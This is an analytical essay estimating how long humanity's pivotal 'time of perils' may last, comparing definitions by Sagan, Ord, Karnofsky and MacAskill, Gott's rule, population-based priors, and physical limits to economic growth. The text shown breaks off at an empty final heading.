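# How long humanity's most important century is likely to last

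## What the pivotal period is and what could end it

The pivotal period is a time when events or choices have an unusually large effect on humanity's whole future. Several philosophers and forecasters think that people alive today are in such a period, or close to the start of one. Some cite weapons and technologies that could kill everyone. Others cite the possibility that whoever controls artificial intelligence, or the AI itself if nobody controls it, will determine how things go for millions of years.

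Estimates of the pivotal period's length range from about a decade to more than ten thousand years. This is partly because people disagree about how fast technology will advance and how dangerous it will be, and partly because people define the period's beginning and end differently. It helps to compare those definitions before comparing the figures.

### Where the period starts and stops

The most widely used picture comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale blue dot* (1994), which imagines planets on which intelligent life discovers science and, with it, the means of destroying itself. Some civilisations agree on limits and survive this "time of perils", while others die. The phrase now refers to a pivotal period of temporarily high existential risk. Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys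 most of humanity's potential. Sagan put the period's length at "a few centuries". He reckoned that someone arriving on Earth at a random moment in its history would have less than a one in ten million chance of landing in this period, which implies a length of under 450 years, given that the planet is 4.5 billion years old.

Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher, arrived at much the same figure. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he called the next few centuries the most important in human history, and in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that we live "during the hinge of history". He thought that if humanity acts wisely over those centuries, it will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period", and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill (2020) collected these remarks in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* and pointed out that Parfit never argued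 for them in print. A period could be decisive without being very dangerous, and most later definitions use only one of the two properties.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines the period by its danger and gives the most exact starting date. In *The Precipice* (2020), he starts it with the first atomic bomb, in 1945, because the threat humanity poses to itself then first exceeded the threat from nature. It ends when humanity either reduces the risk to a sustainable level or destroys itself. Ord expects one of these within "a small number of centuries", since he thinks the present risk (about one in six this century) is too high for humanity to survive for long. He contrasts the period with the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch of human influence on the environment. Both might officially start with the first atomic test, but geological epochs typically last millions of years, and Ord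 thinks of the Precipice as an episode in human history, more like the Enlightenment.

Anyone who says that we live in a time of perils, meaning a period of temporarily high risk, is also making a forecast about how that period ends. As MacAskill notes, if the risk stays high forever, humanity has no long future to protect, and if it will be higher still in some later century, that century may matter more.

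Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, ties the period to a technology instead. In *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021), he argued that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity because of a kind of AI he calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). Such AI would do the research that improves AI and everything else, and could bring a deeply unfamiliar future much sooner than most people imagine.

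Karnofsky's *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* distinguishes two meanings of the phrase, one about humans and one about all intelligent life in the galaxy. In the human meaning, civilisation might end this century, or change so much that humans as we know them are no longer the main force in world events, and this would be the best opportunity humans ever get to influence what comes after them. In the galactic meaning, whatever is in charge after the transition might build very stable civilisations, with values that no longer change, and fill the galaxy with them for billions of years. If something like PASTA arrives this century, Karnofsky roughly estimates at least a 50% chance that the human meaning is true and at least a 25% chance that the galactic meaning is. Someone who gave PASTA a 60% chance of arriving by 2100 would lower these minimums to 30% and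 15%, ignoring any other route to the same outcomes.

"Century" here refers to a calendar period, not to how long the transition takes. Karnofsky suggests that the relevant unit of time shrinks as the world speeds up. He writes that talking bacteria might have claimed to live in the most important five billion years, and someone living through the Scientific Revolution in the most important millennium. A digital person (a conscious person who exists as software) in 2080 might claim to live in the most important decade, and that person's more advanced successors in the most important day. He adds that they could all be right.

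MacAskill's definition is the most precise and the hardest to turn into dates. He measures a period's *influentialness*, meaning how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time rather than investing it. He wanted to know whether altruists should give now or save. At a 5% real return, money grows about 17,000-fold over 200 years, so waiting looks very attractive unless the good opportunities will be gone by then.

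On MacAskill's measure, influentialness depends partly on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the entire human future but had no way of knowing it doesn't count as influential. Somebody who knew in 1910 what Hitler would do, and could have steered him away from politics, does count, even if they did nothing. Influentialness could therefore peak long after the danger starts, once people understand it better. In 2020 MacAskill thought that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, though probably not now. Every date has some degree of influentialness, so when the pivotal period begins and ends depends on the threshold someone chooses.

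MacAskill has since changed his view considerably. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that reasoning from the details of particular technologies had led to better predictions than his earlier style of argument, which relied on how unlikely it is to live at a special time. He called the next five to ten years special because AI is going from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he estimated that the expected variance in the value of the future, roughly how much is still undecided about how well things go, will fall by about a third this century, leaving most of it in place. That could mean a one in three chance that everything gets settled, or near-certainty that some of it does.

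### Whether "importance" is too vague to have edges

Critics of the most-important-century idea object that nobody can tell when such a period begins or ends, because nobody has defined importance. MacAskill concedes that the claim that we live at the most important time is vague. He offers influentialness as one of several ways to make the claim precise, though it may not be the one Parfit had in mind.

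The complaint applies more strongly to Karnofsky. Ranking one century above another requires a test that works for any century without knowing which one it is, and he doesn't give one. In his human meaning, this century is the most important "due to the transition" to a world that humans no longer run, so the definition of the claim includes the reason for it. Without a separate test, it's hard to say how this century compares with the 24th, or when importance has dropped far enough for the period to be over.

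Karnofsky had already partly answered this in the *Some additional detail* post. He chose the phrase largely as a wake-up call about how high the stakes seem to be. If he is right about AI and a galaxy-wide civilisation but wrong about "most important century", perhaps because something even more remarkable happens five billion years from now, he would still think the general idea importantly right. That seems a fair defence of the phrase, but it gives up on using the phrase to time anything. Definitions that name a change somebody could in principle observe, such as risk falling to a low level or some large feature of the future becoming settled, are more usable for questions about length.

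### The lengths people have proposed

According to the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman thinks the risk of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long.

| Who | Length | When it starts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan | A few centuries | When a species becomes able to wipe itself out | Limits on dangerous technology, or destruction |
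| Parfit | The next few centuries | No exact date | Survival, with the option of spreading through the galaxy, or extinction |
| Ord | At most a small number of centuries | 1945 | Risk falls to a sustainable level, or humanity destroys itself |
| Shulman | A few centuries | No exact date | Technology brings the risk close to zero |
| Karnofsky | Within this century, perhaps a few decades | Arrival of AI that automates science | Humans stop being the main force in events, or values stop changing across the galaxy |
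| MacAskill in 2020 | Thousands of years, possibly tens of thousands | No sharp start | Growth slows, or civilisation spreads among the stars |
| MacAskill in the 80,000 Hours interview | Five to ten years | Mid-2020s | AI's one-time rise to a large share of the economy is over |

Unlike the others, the last row times a burst of AI progress, and MacAskill doesn't claim that the future will be settled when the burst stops.

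### Five ways it could end

An existential catastrophe would end the period under any of these definitions. Ord counts extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually. Humanity's period would be over, but that species would presumably face a time of perils of its own.

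Sagan and Ord hope the period will end in lasting safety, but it is hard to know when safety is lasting. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes one possible future in which AI that shares human goals helps humanity through a first time of perils, but another great danger appears later. That could count as two short periods or one long one. The choice might change the estimated length by thousands of years, and no evidence about risk would settle it.

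Lock-in is a large and lasting reduction in the range of ways some feature of the future could turn out. For example, powerful people could hold many different values in the long run, and lock-in would rule out most of them. One proposed mechanism is an AI that enforces one constitution indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that people can substantially influence the long-term future by affecting which values, institutions and distributions of power get locked in, as well as by reducing existential risk. If they're right, the pivotal period could end without anybody dying and without the world becoming any safer. A permanent global tyranny could be both a lock-in and a catastrophe, so anyone adding up the probabilities has to count it only once.

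Lock-in also has no sharp boundary. The Forethought essay treats it as an extreme case of *persistent path-dependence*, meaning an effect that could easily have been otherwise, lasts for much of civilisation's future and predictably changes that future's expected value. There is no obvious point at which enough of these effects have accumulated for the pivotal period to be over.

It is less clear whether a technological slowdown would end the period. MacAskill regards fast progress as the strongest argument for thinking the present unusually influential. When inventions come quickly, a given century is more likely to contain one of the few that decide humanity's future. If the pace drops, because growth runs out of room or because humanity reaches technological maturity (the point at which nearly every technology that can be invented has been invented), a given century is less likely to contain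 one. But a slowdown on its own wouldn't end Ord's Precipice, because a civilisation that stagnated with today's nuclear arsenals would still be in danger from them.

Finally, the period could end when people spread into space. Parfit thought it would be less critical then, because a single asteroid could no longer kill everyone. MacAskill adds that people today hold a large share of all resources and can talk to almost anyone almost instantly. The nearest other solar system is four light-years away, so a group would find it much harder to steer an interstellar civilisation.

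Karnofsky treats expansion through the galaxy as what makes the period important. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he suggests that technology for rapid expansion could arrive this century, and that the century could then determine the galaxy's future for tens of billions of years. Even if expansion started 100,000 years from now, he says in the series, we would still be living in the tiny sliver of time in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated. This is about the most generous definition of the period on offer, and it covers far more time than the few centuries that Ord worries about.

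### When several ends compete

The pivotal period ends at the first event that counts as an ending under the chosen definition. A useful concept here is the *hazard rate*, the chance that an event happens in the next unit of time, given that it has not happened yet.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that catastrophe has a constant hazard rate of 0.2 per century, and that lasting safety and lock-in each have a constant rate of 0.3. (The rates apply continuously, so 0.2 per century means about 0.2% each year.) The total rate is 0.8 per century, so the chance that the period is still going after $t$ centuries is $e^{-0.8t}$, and its mean length is $1/0.8 = 1.25$ centuries, or 125 years. The chance that a particular end comes first is its share of the total rate, which is $0.2/0.8$, or 25%, for catastrophe and 37.5% each for safety and lock-in.

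The combined average is shorter than the average for any single process. Catastrophe alone would take 500 years on average to end the period, and safety alone or lock-in alone would each take about 333. The period's length also varies widely around the mean. In this toy model, it has an even chance of ending within 87 years and a one in five chance of lasting more than 200.

A long pivotal period isn't in itself bad, because making the world safer can lengthen it. Halving the catastrophe rate to 0.1 raises the mean length to about 143 years and lowers the chance that catastrophe comes first from 25% to 14%.

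The period's expected length depends on how it is defined. If it is defined only by danger, lock-in doesn't count as an end, so the total rate is 0.5 and the mean is two centuries, assuming that lock-in doesn't change the other two rates. That is 75 years longer than if lock-in counted, and the difference comes only from the definition.

Real hazard rates are very unlikely to be constant. Ord expects the risk to grow each century unless humanity's wisdom catches up with its power, and the rate for lasting safety may be close to zero until certain technologies exist and then jump. The same approach works with changing rates if $0.8t$ is replaced by the total hazard accumulated up to time $t$, and the mean length is still the area under the resulting survival curve. The most serious omission in the constant-rate version is that one event could change all the rates together. Artificial general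 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, might sharply raise the chances of catastrophe, safety and lock-in within the same few years. The length of the period would then depend mostly on when AGI arrives, and an average over calmer centuries would be a poor guide to it.

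## What the period's age and humanity's future numbers imply

Most evidence about how the pivotal period could end concerns particular causes, such as weapons or AI. But it may be possible to roughly estimate the period's length before looking at any cause, using how long it has already lasted or how many people will ever live. Both approaches have defenders, and both depend heavily on assumptions that are easy to miss.

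### Gott's rule

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, quotes the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's account of visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If a quarter of the Wall's life was over, its future would be three times as long as its past, or 24 years. If three quarters was over, its future would be a third as long as its past, or 2⅔ years. So the Wall had a 50% chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, and Gott published the method in *Nature* in 1993.

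The same reasoning works for any level of confidence. If something is $a$ years old, the chance that it lasts at least $x$ more years is

$$\frac{a}{a+x}$$

For 95% confidence, Gott excludes the first and last fortieth of a species' total lifespan, which leaves a future between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. *Homo sapiens* is 200,000 years old, so this gives it between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

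Applied to the pivotal period in 2026, the rule gives these figures:

| Start | Age | 50% range for the years left | 95% range | Chance of more than 1,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 (the first atomic bomb) | 81 years | 27 to 243 | 2 to 3,159 | 7% |
| 1800 (early industrial growth) | 226 years | 75 to 678 | 6 to 8,814 | 18% |
| 2023 (recent AI progress) | 3 years | 1 to 9 | 1 month to 117 years | 0.3% |

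Every range is a multiple of the period's age, so starting the period in 1800 instead of 1945 makes every range 2.8 times as long. Dating the period from recent AI progress gives an even chance that it ends within three years. The rule can't be applied to a period that hasn't started, and Karnofsky's may not have, since it begins with AI that can automate science.

Gott's rule gives a median for the time remaining (81 years, if the period began in 1945) but no finite average, because the chance of a longer future shrinks too slowly as the length increases.

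### When age is informative

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) objects that Gott's rule answers a different question from the one people use it for. The paper considers a huge collection of things that are in progress and started at random times. Whatever they are, half of them will last at least as long again as they already have, but this describes the collection as a whole. Once you know the age of one member, you should compare it only with others of the same age, and how long those last depends on what sort of thing they are.

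Let $S(T)$ be the probability, judged beforehand, that a period of this kind lasts at least $T$ years. Once the period has reached age $a$, the chance that it lasts at least $x$ more years is $S(a+x)/S(a)$. This formula does not depend on the visit coming at a random time. Gott's figures follow only if $S(T)$ is proportional to $1/T$, which is the right choice for someone who has no idea whether such periods typically last days or millennia.

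The answer is very different if hazard rates are constant, because the period's age then doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. If the combined rate is 0.8 per century, as in the earlier example with invented numbers, the period has an even chance of ending within the next 87 years whether it began in 1945 or in 1800.

Caves tried to settle the matter with a bet. In December 1999 he made a notarised list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department. Six were over ten years old, and he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of them, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of doing so. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule only applied to a dog picked at random from the list. By 2008 all six dogs had died.

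Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, think this attacks a claim Gott never made. They read the rule as applying only when you have no other information about how long the thing lasts, and everyone has plenty of information about dogs. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees two, one that has been spouting for minutes and another for years. The visitor would be much more surprised to see the second one stop. In *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), Monton and Roush had called Gott's reasoning self-refuting, but in 2005 Monton added a note saying he now thought it was mostly right.

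The two sides are fairly close. Caves accepts Gott's rule as the best bet when you can't identify any relevant time scale, and Monton and Kierland accept that better information overrides it. They still disagree about the derivation, but for the pivotal period it matters more whether we can identify any relevant time scales. We can identify some, such as how long the economy can keep growing at its present rate, or how soon AGI might arrive. We have no record of other civilisations' dangerous periods, so Gott's rule is a reasonable place to start, but I expect almost any decent evidence about causes to replace it.

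Gott's rule also assumes that we are observing the period at a random moment, which is doubtful. Wedding guests see a marriage on its first day, so the rule would wrongly give it an even chance of ending by the next. People who write about the pivotal period may also be seeing it early, because the subject attracted attention when the dangers were new. If so, more of the period is still to come than the rule implies.

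It also isn't obvious that the random draw should be over years. Asteroid strikes are equally likely in any year, and *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* calculates that someone who lives for 100 of humanity's 300,000 years has about a 0.03% chance of being alive for the biggest one. But new apocalyptic weapons were far more likely to appear in the 20th century than in a century around 184,500 BC, because there were more people and they knew more. Counting people instead of years would shorten the forecast for a period that began in 1800, since far fewer people were alive in its first half than in its second.

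Even if these problems could be fixed, the 95% range for a 1945 start covers nearly every length anyone has proposed. Caves complained to Physics World that anyone could have the same success by writing down such a long time-scale. The 50% range is more informative. It happens to agree with Sagan and Ord's "few centuries", but it would have agreed with "a few decades" if someone had applied the rule in 1960.

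### A random draw from everyone who will ever live

MacAskill's base-rate argument uses population instead of age. It relies on the *self-sampling assumption*, which holds that, before looking at the evidence, you should reason as if you were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. By the same reasoning, a random person in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the country's 100 funniest people.

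MacAskill then considers the claim that people alive today are among the million most influential people ever. If humanity settled just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people might still be to come, and the starting probability of the claim would be one in a million trillion. That is about as likely as dealing three royal flushes in a row from a shuffled pack. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the starting probability would be one in 100 million.

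Raising a starting probability of one in 100 million to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance gives a factor of about three. MacAskill thinks the arguments for a pivotal period can't deserve much more weight than that, because they are informal and mostly about future events. Someone who concludes that they live at the most influential time ever is more likely to have made a mistake in their reasoning than to be right. MacAskill quotes Li Si, a philosopher of China's Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

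MacAskill now trusts this style of argument less. It still matters for estimating how long the period lasts, because a longer period contains more people, so finding yourself in one is less surprising. Suppose each century contains ten billion people and 100 trillion people will ever live. A random person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of living in a pivotal period that lasts one century, and a 1 in 100 chance if it lasts 10,000 years. Learning that you live in the period seems to favour the longer length by 100 to 1.

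That advantage disappears if you know when the period began. Its first 81 years contain the same number of people whether it lasts a century or a hundred centuries, so for a fixed total population, a random person is equally likely to live in those years either way. This is essentially Caves's point about known ages. The population argument therefore favours a long period only when you can't tell how far through it you are. That is the case under MacAskill's definition, which has no clear starting date, but not under Ord's.

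MacAskill also considers a weaker claim, that people today are among the most influential of those who will live in the next 1,000 years. If 100 billion people live in that time, the starting probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000, which would take much less evidence to overcome. But he thinks the reasons for considering the present special, such as fast growth and life on a single planet, apply about equally to any time in the next few centuries. They are therefore better reasons to think this millennium matters more than later ones than to think this century matters more than the next. If he's right, they suggest a period of at least several centuries.

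### Ord's alternative starting point

Ord thinks MacAskill starts from the wrong prior, meaning the probability assigned before looking at the evidence. Time stretches indefinitely into the future, and Ord argues that in such cases the probability should be lower for more distant times. A more specific reason is that extinction or a complete lock-in can happen only once, so an early occurrence prevents any later one.

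Suppose that such an event has the same chance of happening in every century, but nobody knows what that chance is. If every value between zero and one is equally plausible at the outset, a result called *Laplace's rule of succession* says that after $n$ centuries without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of a decisive event this century. Ord prefers a version of this estimate that puts more weight on chances near zero and one, which gives about half that figure. He would also count people instead of years. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the coming century counts as about a twentieth of human history so far. That raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% on his preferred version.

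A prior that favours early times doesn't really favour a short pivotal period. If each later century contains as many people as Ord assumes for this one, the 5% version gives an even chance that the decisive event is more than 2,100 years away. Counting years instead of people gives an even chance that it's more than 200,000 years away. To get an answer of a few centuries or less, you have to start counting from something recent, like 1945, which amounts to using Gott's rule. Ord noted that the two approaches produce the same kind of prior.

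MacAskill calls the proposal a red herring. He agrees that early people are more likely to be influential, but he wants specific arguments, rather than the prior, to support that conclusion. He also objects that the answer depends heavily on when you start counting, that Ord's prior would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago, and that it treats "most influential" differently from other superlatives. He pointed out to Ord that under Laplace's rule the first human would have been 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if they expected billions of people to follow.

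Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a later person from being stronger. He conceded that the simplest version fits the past badly, since it gives humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through its first 2,000 centuries without a decisive event. But he thought MacAskill's prior had a worse problem, because it practically rules out extinction or permanent lock-in during the next century before anyone has looked at the evidence.

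Part of the trouble is that MacAskill is ranking people by how much good they can do, while Ord is estimating when a one-off event will happen. The period's length depends on when it ends, so Ord's approach seems better suited to estimating it. But MacAskill's complaint about the starting date still applies to Ord's approach, and I don't see a good way to answer that complaint without bringing in causes.

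### Mogensen's reply to MacAskill

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, accepts the self-sampling assumption for the sake of argument but disputes how MacAskill uses it. MacAskill's version of the hypothesis assumes a vast future population. Parfit, however, called this the most dangerous period in history, so on his view that population may never exist. If MacAskill's version is taken literally, anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

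Mogensen suggests an obvious repair, which is to assume only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. But then the calculation changes. Let $N$ be the number of people still to come, in millions, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for an average over the possible futures, weighted by probability. For any particular $N$, the chance of being among the million most influential is $1/N$. When $N$ is unknown, the overall chance is

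$$\mathbb{E}\left(\frac{1}{N}\right), \quad \text{which is not the same as} \quad \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}(N)}$$

The difference can be huge, because a few enormous futures can dominate the average of $N$, while the average of $1/N$ depends mostly on the small ones. Mogensen supposes, for example, a one in ten chance that nobody comes after the 7.7 billion people now alive. Those futures alone contribute $0.1 \times 1/7{,}700$, or about 1 in 77,000, which is 13 orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

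I think Mogensen is right about the mathematics, but his correction raises the probability of a short period that ends in extinction much more than that of one humanity survives. Nearly all of that 1 in 77,000 comes from futures in which humanity dies out very soon. If a trillion trillion people follow, the chance of being among the million most influential is still one in a million trillion. MacAskill attributes to Parfit the view that *if* civilisation survives the next few centuries, people today are among the most influential ever, and Mogensen's correction barely raises the probability of that conditional claim.

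So the correction makes it less surprising to live in a brief period that ends in extinction, but it does little to support the more hopeful view that a few dangerous centuries lead to a very long and safe future. Someone who holds that view needs a further reason to expect influence to be concentrated early, such as Ord's point that a decisive event can only happen once. Mogensen's figure of 1 in 77,000 is also still low. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of more than 8,000, although the figure is a minimum and would be higher if near-term extinction were more likely.

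### Whether the most influential people are yet to come

MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on the choice of prior. He claims that people have become more influential over time, mainly because they know more and have better opportunities. He expects both to keep improving, so later people should be even more influential.

MacAskill's main comparison is with a well-educated European in 1600. That person probably believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw. They had no idea how long humanity might last, and they thought that women and people of other races had lower moral standing. MacAskill would much rather they had saved their money and passed it on to us than spent it trying to improve the long-run future. He thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 and 1970. Scientists only developed the idea of nuclear winter in the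 1980s, and population ethics, which studies how to value the creation of new people, only became a serious field after Parfit's 1984 book.

If people today are already in the pivotal period and its peak is three centuries away, the period has at least three centuries left. MacAskill doesn't expect influence to rise forever. He accepts that the growth of understanding will slow, and says it may have been slowing for 50 years already. Once understanding levels off, altruists would have less reason to wait. The peak should therefore come around the time understanding stops improving quickly, as long as there is still something left to influence.

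Mogensen doubts that influence has been rising. MacAskill compares several past dates with the present, but he says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. His comparisons mostly support the claim that people today are more influential than everyone before them. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so that claim is very improbable under the self-sampling assumption. This puts MacAskill's two arguments in tension, though it doesn't refute the claim.

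One reason to expect earlier people to have more influence is that they can affect later people and not the other way round. MacAskill concedes that people in 1600 may be an exception to his trend, because they could shape values that lasted for a very long time, including through religious institutions. His definition of influentialness excludes some of this influence because it counts only direct spending, not investment. Mogensen finds that distinction unclear, since MacAskill treats spending time to create more altruists as investment but apparently treats changing a society's values in some other lasting way as direct spending.

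If the good people can do by investing has risen exactly as fast as the good they can do by spending directly, then direct spending would look better with each century. But that trend would be no reason to save, and so no reason to think that the best time to act is still ahead.

I think the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that knowledge and opportunities will keep growing together. Historians today know far more than anyone did in 1914 about how to prevent the First World War, but they can no longer prevent it. Similarly, if lock-in came in 2100, people in 2200 might understand perfectly what their ancestors should have done but be unable to act on it. If extinction came instead, there would be no one left to learn or act. The past trend can't rule out either outcome, because it comes entirely from centuries in which nothing had closed off the future.

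Even if the trend continues, it is a trend in knowledge, so converting it into years requires a guess about the speed of research. MacAskill's picture of decades or centuries of further learning assumes roughly the historical pace. If AI did three centuries' worth of research in 30 years, the peak would be about 30 years away by the same argument.

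## How long today's economic growth can continue

MacAskill thinks fast economic and technological progress is the best reason for calling the present unusually influential, so it matters how long that progress can last. Physical limits allow it to continue for thousands of years at most, and trends in research and population suggest it will slow much sooner. But slower progress might also lengthen the pivotal period by delaying whatever technology would end it.

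### The physical limit

Suppose the economy has room to grow by a factor of $M$, and grows at a steady yearly rate $g$. After $T$ years it is $(1+g)^T$ times its present size. That can't be more than $M$, so taking logarithms gives

$$T \le \frac{\ln M}{\ln(1+g)}$$

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Limits to growth* (2009) that growth at current rates can't last another 10,000 years. If the world economy kept doubling every 15 years, it would be $10^{200}$ times as large by then, but the galaxy has only about $10^{70}$ atoms (figures quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*).

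In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky makes the same case with slower growth. He assumes 2% a year, roughly the rate at which the richest economies grow, because the higher world figure includes poor countries catching up. After 8,200 years, the economy would be about $3 \times 10^{70}$ times its present size. Nobody could get beyond the galaxy in that time, even at the speed of light. Karnofsky estimates the number of atoms available by dividing a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass (4.5 trillion suns) by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. The result is $5.4 \times 10^{69}$ atoms, so each atom would have to support more than five of today's world economies.

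Karnofsky's atom count is too high, but correcting it barely changes how long growth can last. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) puts the mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings at 1.5 trillion suns, only about 6.5% of which is ordinary matter. These figures reduce Karnofsky's count by 98%. At 2% growth, each factor of ten in $M$ changes the time to the limit by only 116 years, so growth would reach the limit less than 200 years sooner.

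The growth rate matters much more, as do really large disagreements about $M$:

| Room to grow ($M$) | 0.2% a year | 0.5% a year | 2% a year | 3.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,460 years | 1,390 years | 350 years | 200 years |
| $10^{10}$ | 11,500 years | 4,620 years | 1,160 years | 670 years |
| $10^{70}$ | 80,700 years | 32,300 years | 8,140 years | 4,690 years |

The last column uses MacAskill's figure for recent world growth. An economy that doubled every year, which AI might make possible, would use up even the largest $M$ within about 250 years.

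Nobody knows what $M$ is. One atom per world economy is a deliberately absurd ceiling, and the real one could be far lower. *Steps Up the Ladder*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, estimates that humanity has become about $10^9$ times more capable since two million years ago, when it numbered perhaps a thousand. If the economy could grow by another factor of $10^{10}$, that would be slightly more growth, counted in factors of ten, than in all of human history so far. At 2% a year, it would take about 1,160 years.

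### Energy and waste heat

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy applied the same arithmetic to energy. The world uses about 18 trillion watts. Murphy assumes that this grows by 2.3% a year, which is close to the average of the past century and amounts to a tenfold increase every century. At that rate, in just over 400 years humanity would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and in 1,300 years it would need the Sun's entire output. About 1,100 years after that, it would need the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy. Karnofsky cites an earlier version of this calculation, which gives 2,500 years in total. Humanity could not reach the final stage in that time, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

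A new energy source such as fusion wouldn't help much on Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet gets rid of heat only by radiating it into space. More heat means a hotter surface. Murphy's estimate of the surface temperature, in kelvin, is

$$\left(\frac{S + p\,e^{rt}}{4\sigma}\right)^{1/4} + 33$$

Here $S$ is the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 960 watts per square metre of the disc it presents to the Sun. The waste heat in the year 2000 is $p$, about 0.1 watts per square metre of the same disc. Waste heat then grows at rate $r$ for $t$ years. The constant $\sigma$ relates temperature to radiation, and the 33 roughly accounts for the greenhouse effect. Waste heat today is about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight. If it grew by 2.3% a year, it would match the sunlight in roughly 400 years, and the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water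 soon afterwards.

Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, likewise conclude that energy and heat would cap the size of Earth's economy even if it stopped emitting carbon. Moving industry into space would avoid the heat problem, but while people mostly live and work on Earth, energy use can grow by a factor of about 10,000, not $10^{70}$.

Murphy doesn't expect growth to get anywhere near these limits. Energy growth has been weakening for 50 years, and he thinks it was almost entirely due to fossil fuels, whose expansion will probably end within decades.

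### Whether value needs matter or energy

One objection to physical limits on growth is that an economy can grow without using more materials. People pay for music, advice and better medicines, and a song can be better without using more material. Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* describes a long-running dispute in which natural scientists tend to stress finite resources, while economists answer that better productivity and substitutes can relax those limits.

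Some evidence supports the economists. By Murphy's figures, the world economy has grown at about 3% a year while energy use has grown at about 2%, so the energy needed for each dollar of output has fallen by about 1% a year. Murphy thinks this decline can't go on for long. Electric motors are already 80 to 90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light.

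Murphy also uses prices to argue that the economy can't keep growing indefinitely after physical growth stops. Suppose physical growth stops when half the economy depends on physical resources, but the economy keeps growing tenfold every century. The physical part would shrink to 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would become almost free, even though everybody needs them and nobody can produce more. One person could then afford to buy the whole supply and raise the price. If the non-physical share can't rise above 75%, a limit Murphy picks arbitrarily, the economy can only double after physical growth stops, which would take about 30 years at 2.3% a year.

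This argument is weaker than the one from heat. Food takes a much smaller share of income in rich countries than it did two centuries ago, and nobody has cornered the market. This suggests that the non-physical share could go well above 75%, though it doesn't refute Murphy, because the supply of food was growing throughout that time.

In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky grants that value might not depend on the amount of matter. In principle, somebody could invent an experience that the market values at $10^{85}$ dollars, and a single person having it would make the economy big enough. But a risk-neutral person who valued their own life at no more than a year of world output would then accept near-certain death for a 1 in $10^{71}$ chance of having it. If one such person for every atom in the galaxy took the bet, there would be about a 90% chance that they would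 all die without having the experience.

Karnofsky then tries to be as generous as he can. He supposes that the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, that every second of a whole year was that good, and that every atom in the galaxy was a person having such a year. He calculates that with 2% growth, the economy would reach that level in 9,150 years. He uses ten times too many seconds in a year, and the correct figure is about 9,000. After another 1,200 years of the same growth, each atom's year would have to be about 20 billion times better.

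Karnofsky accepts that this doesn't prove 2% growth impossible. He argues that we would need a positive reason to expect it, and that a trend only a couple of centuries old is not much of a reason. He also assumes that growth means a real increase in everything people value about the economy. Measured GDP could presumably keep rising for longer if it became a poor measure of what people value.

A limit on growth can also be calculated from information instead of atoms. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the space humanity could reach in 100,000 years could hold at most about $10^{134}$ bits. Even if each bit were worth as much as today's entire world economy, 2% annual growth would reach that limit in about 15,600 years. So if value is proportional to any physical quantity, even an exotic one, the choice of quantity moves the limit by thousands of years, not millions. Growth could continue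 past the limit only if the value of a given arrangement of matter kept growing exponentially. They also argue that value is finite even in a much broader sense, but that larger limit doesn't give a useful date.

### What a limit on growth can date

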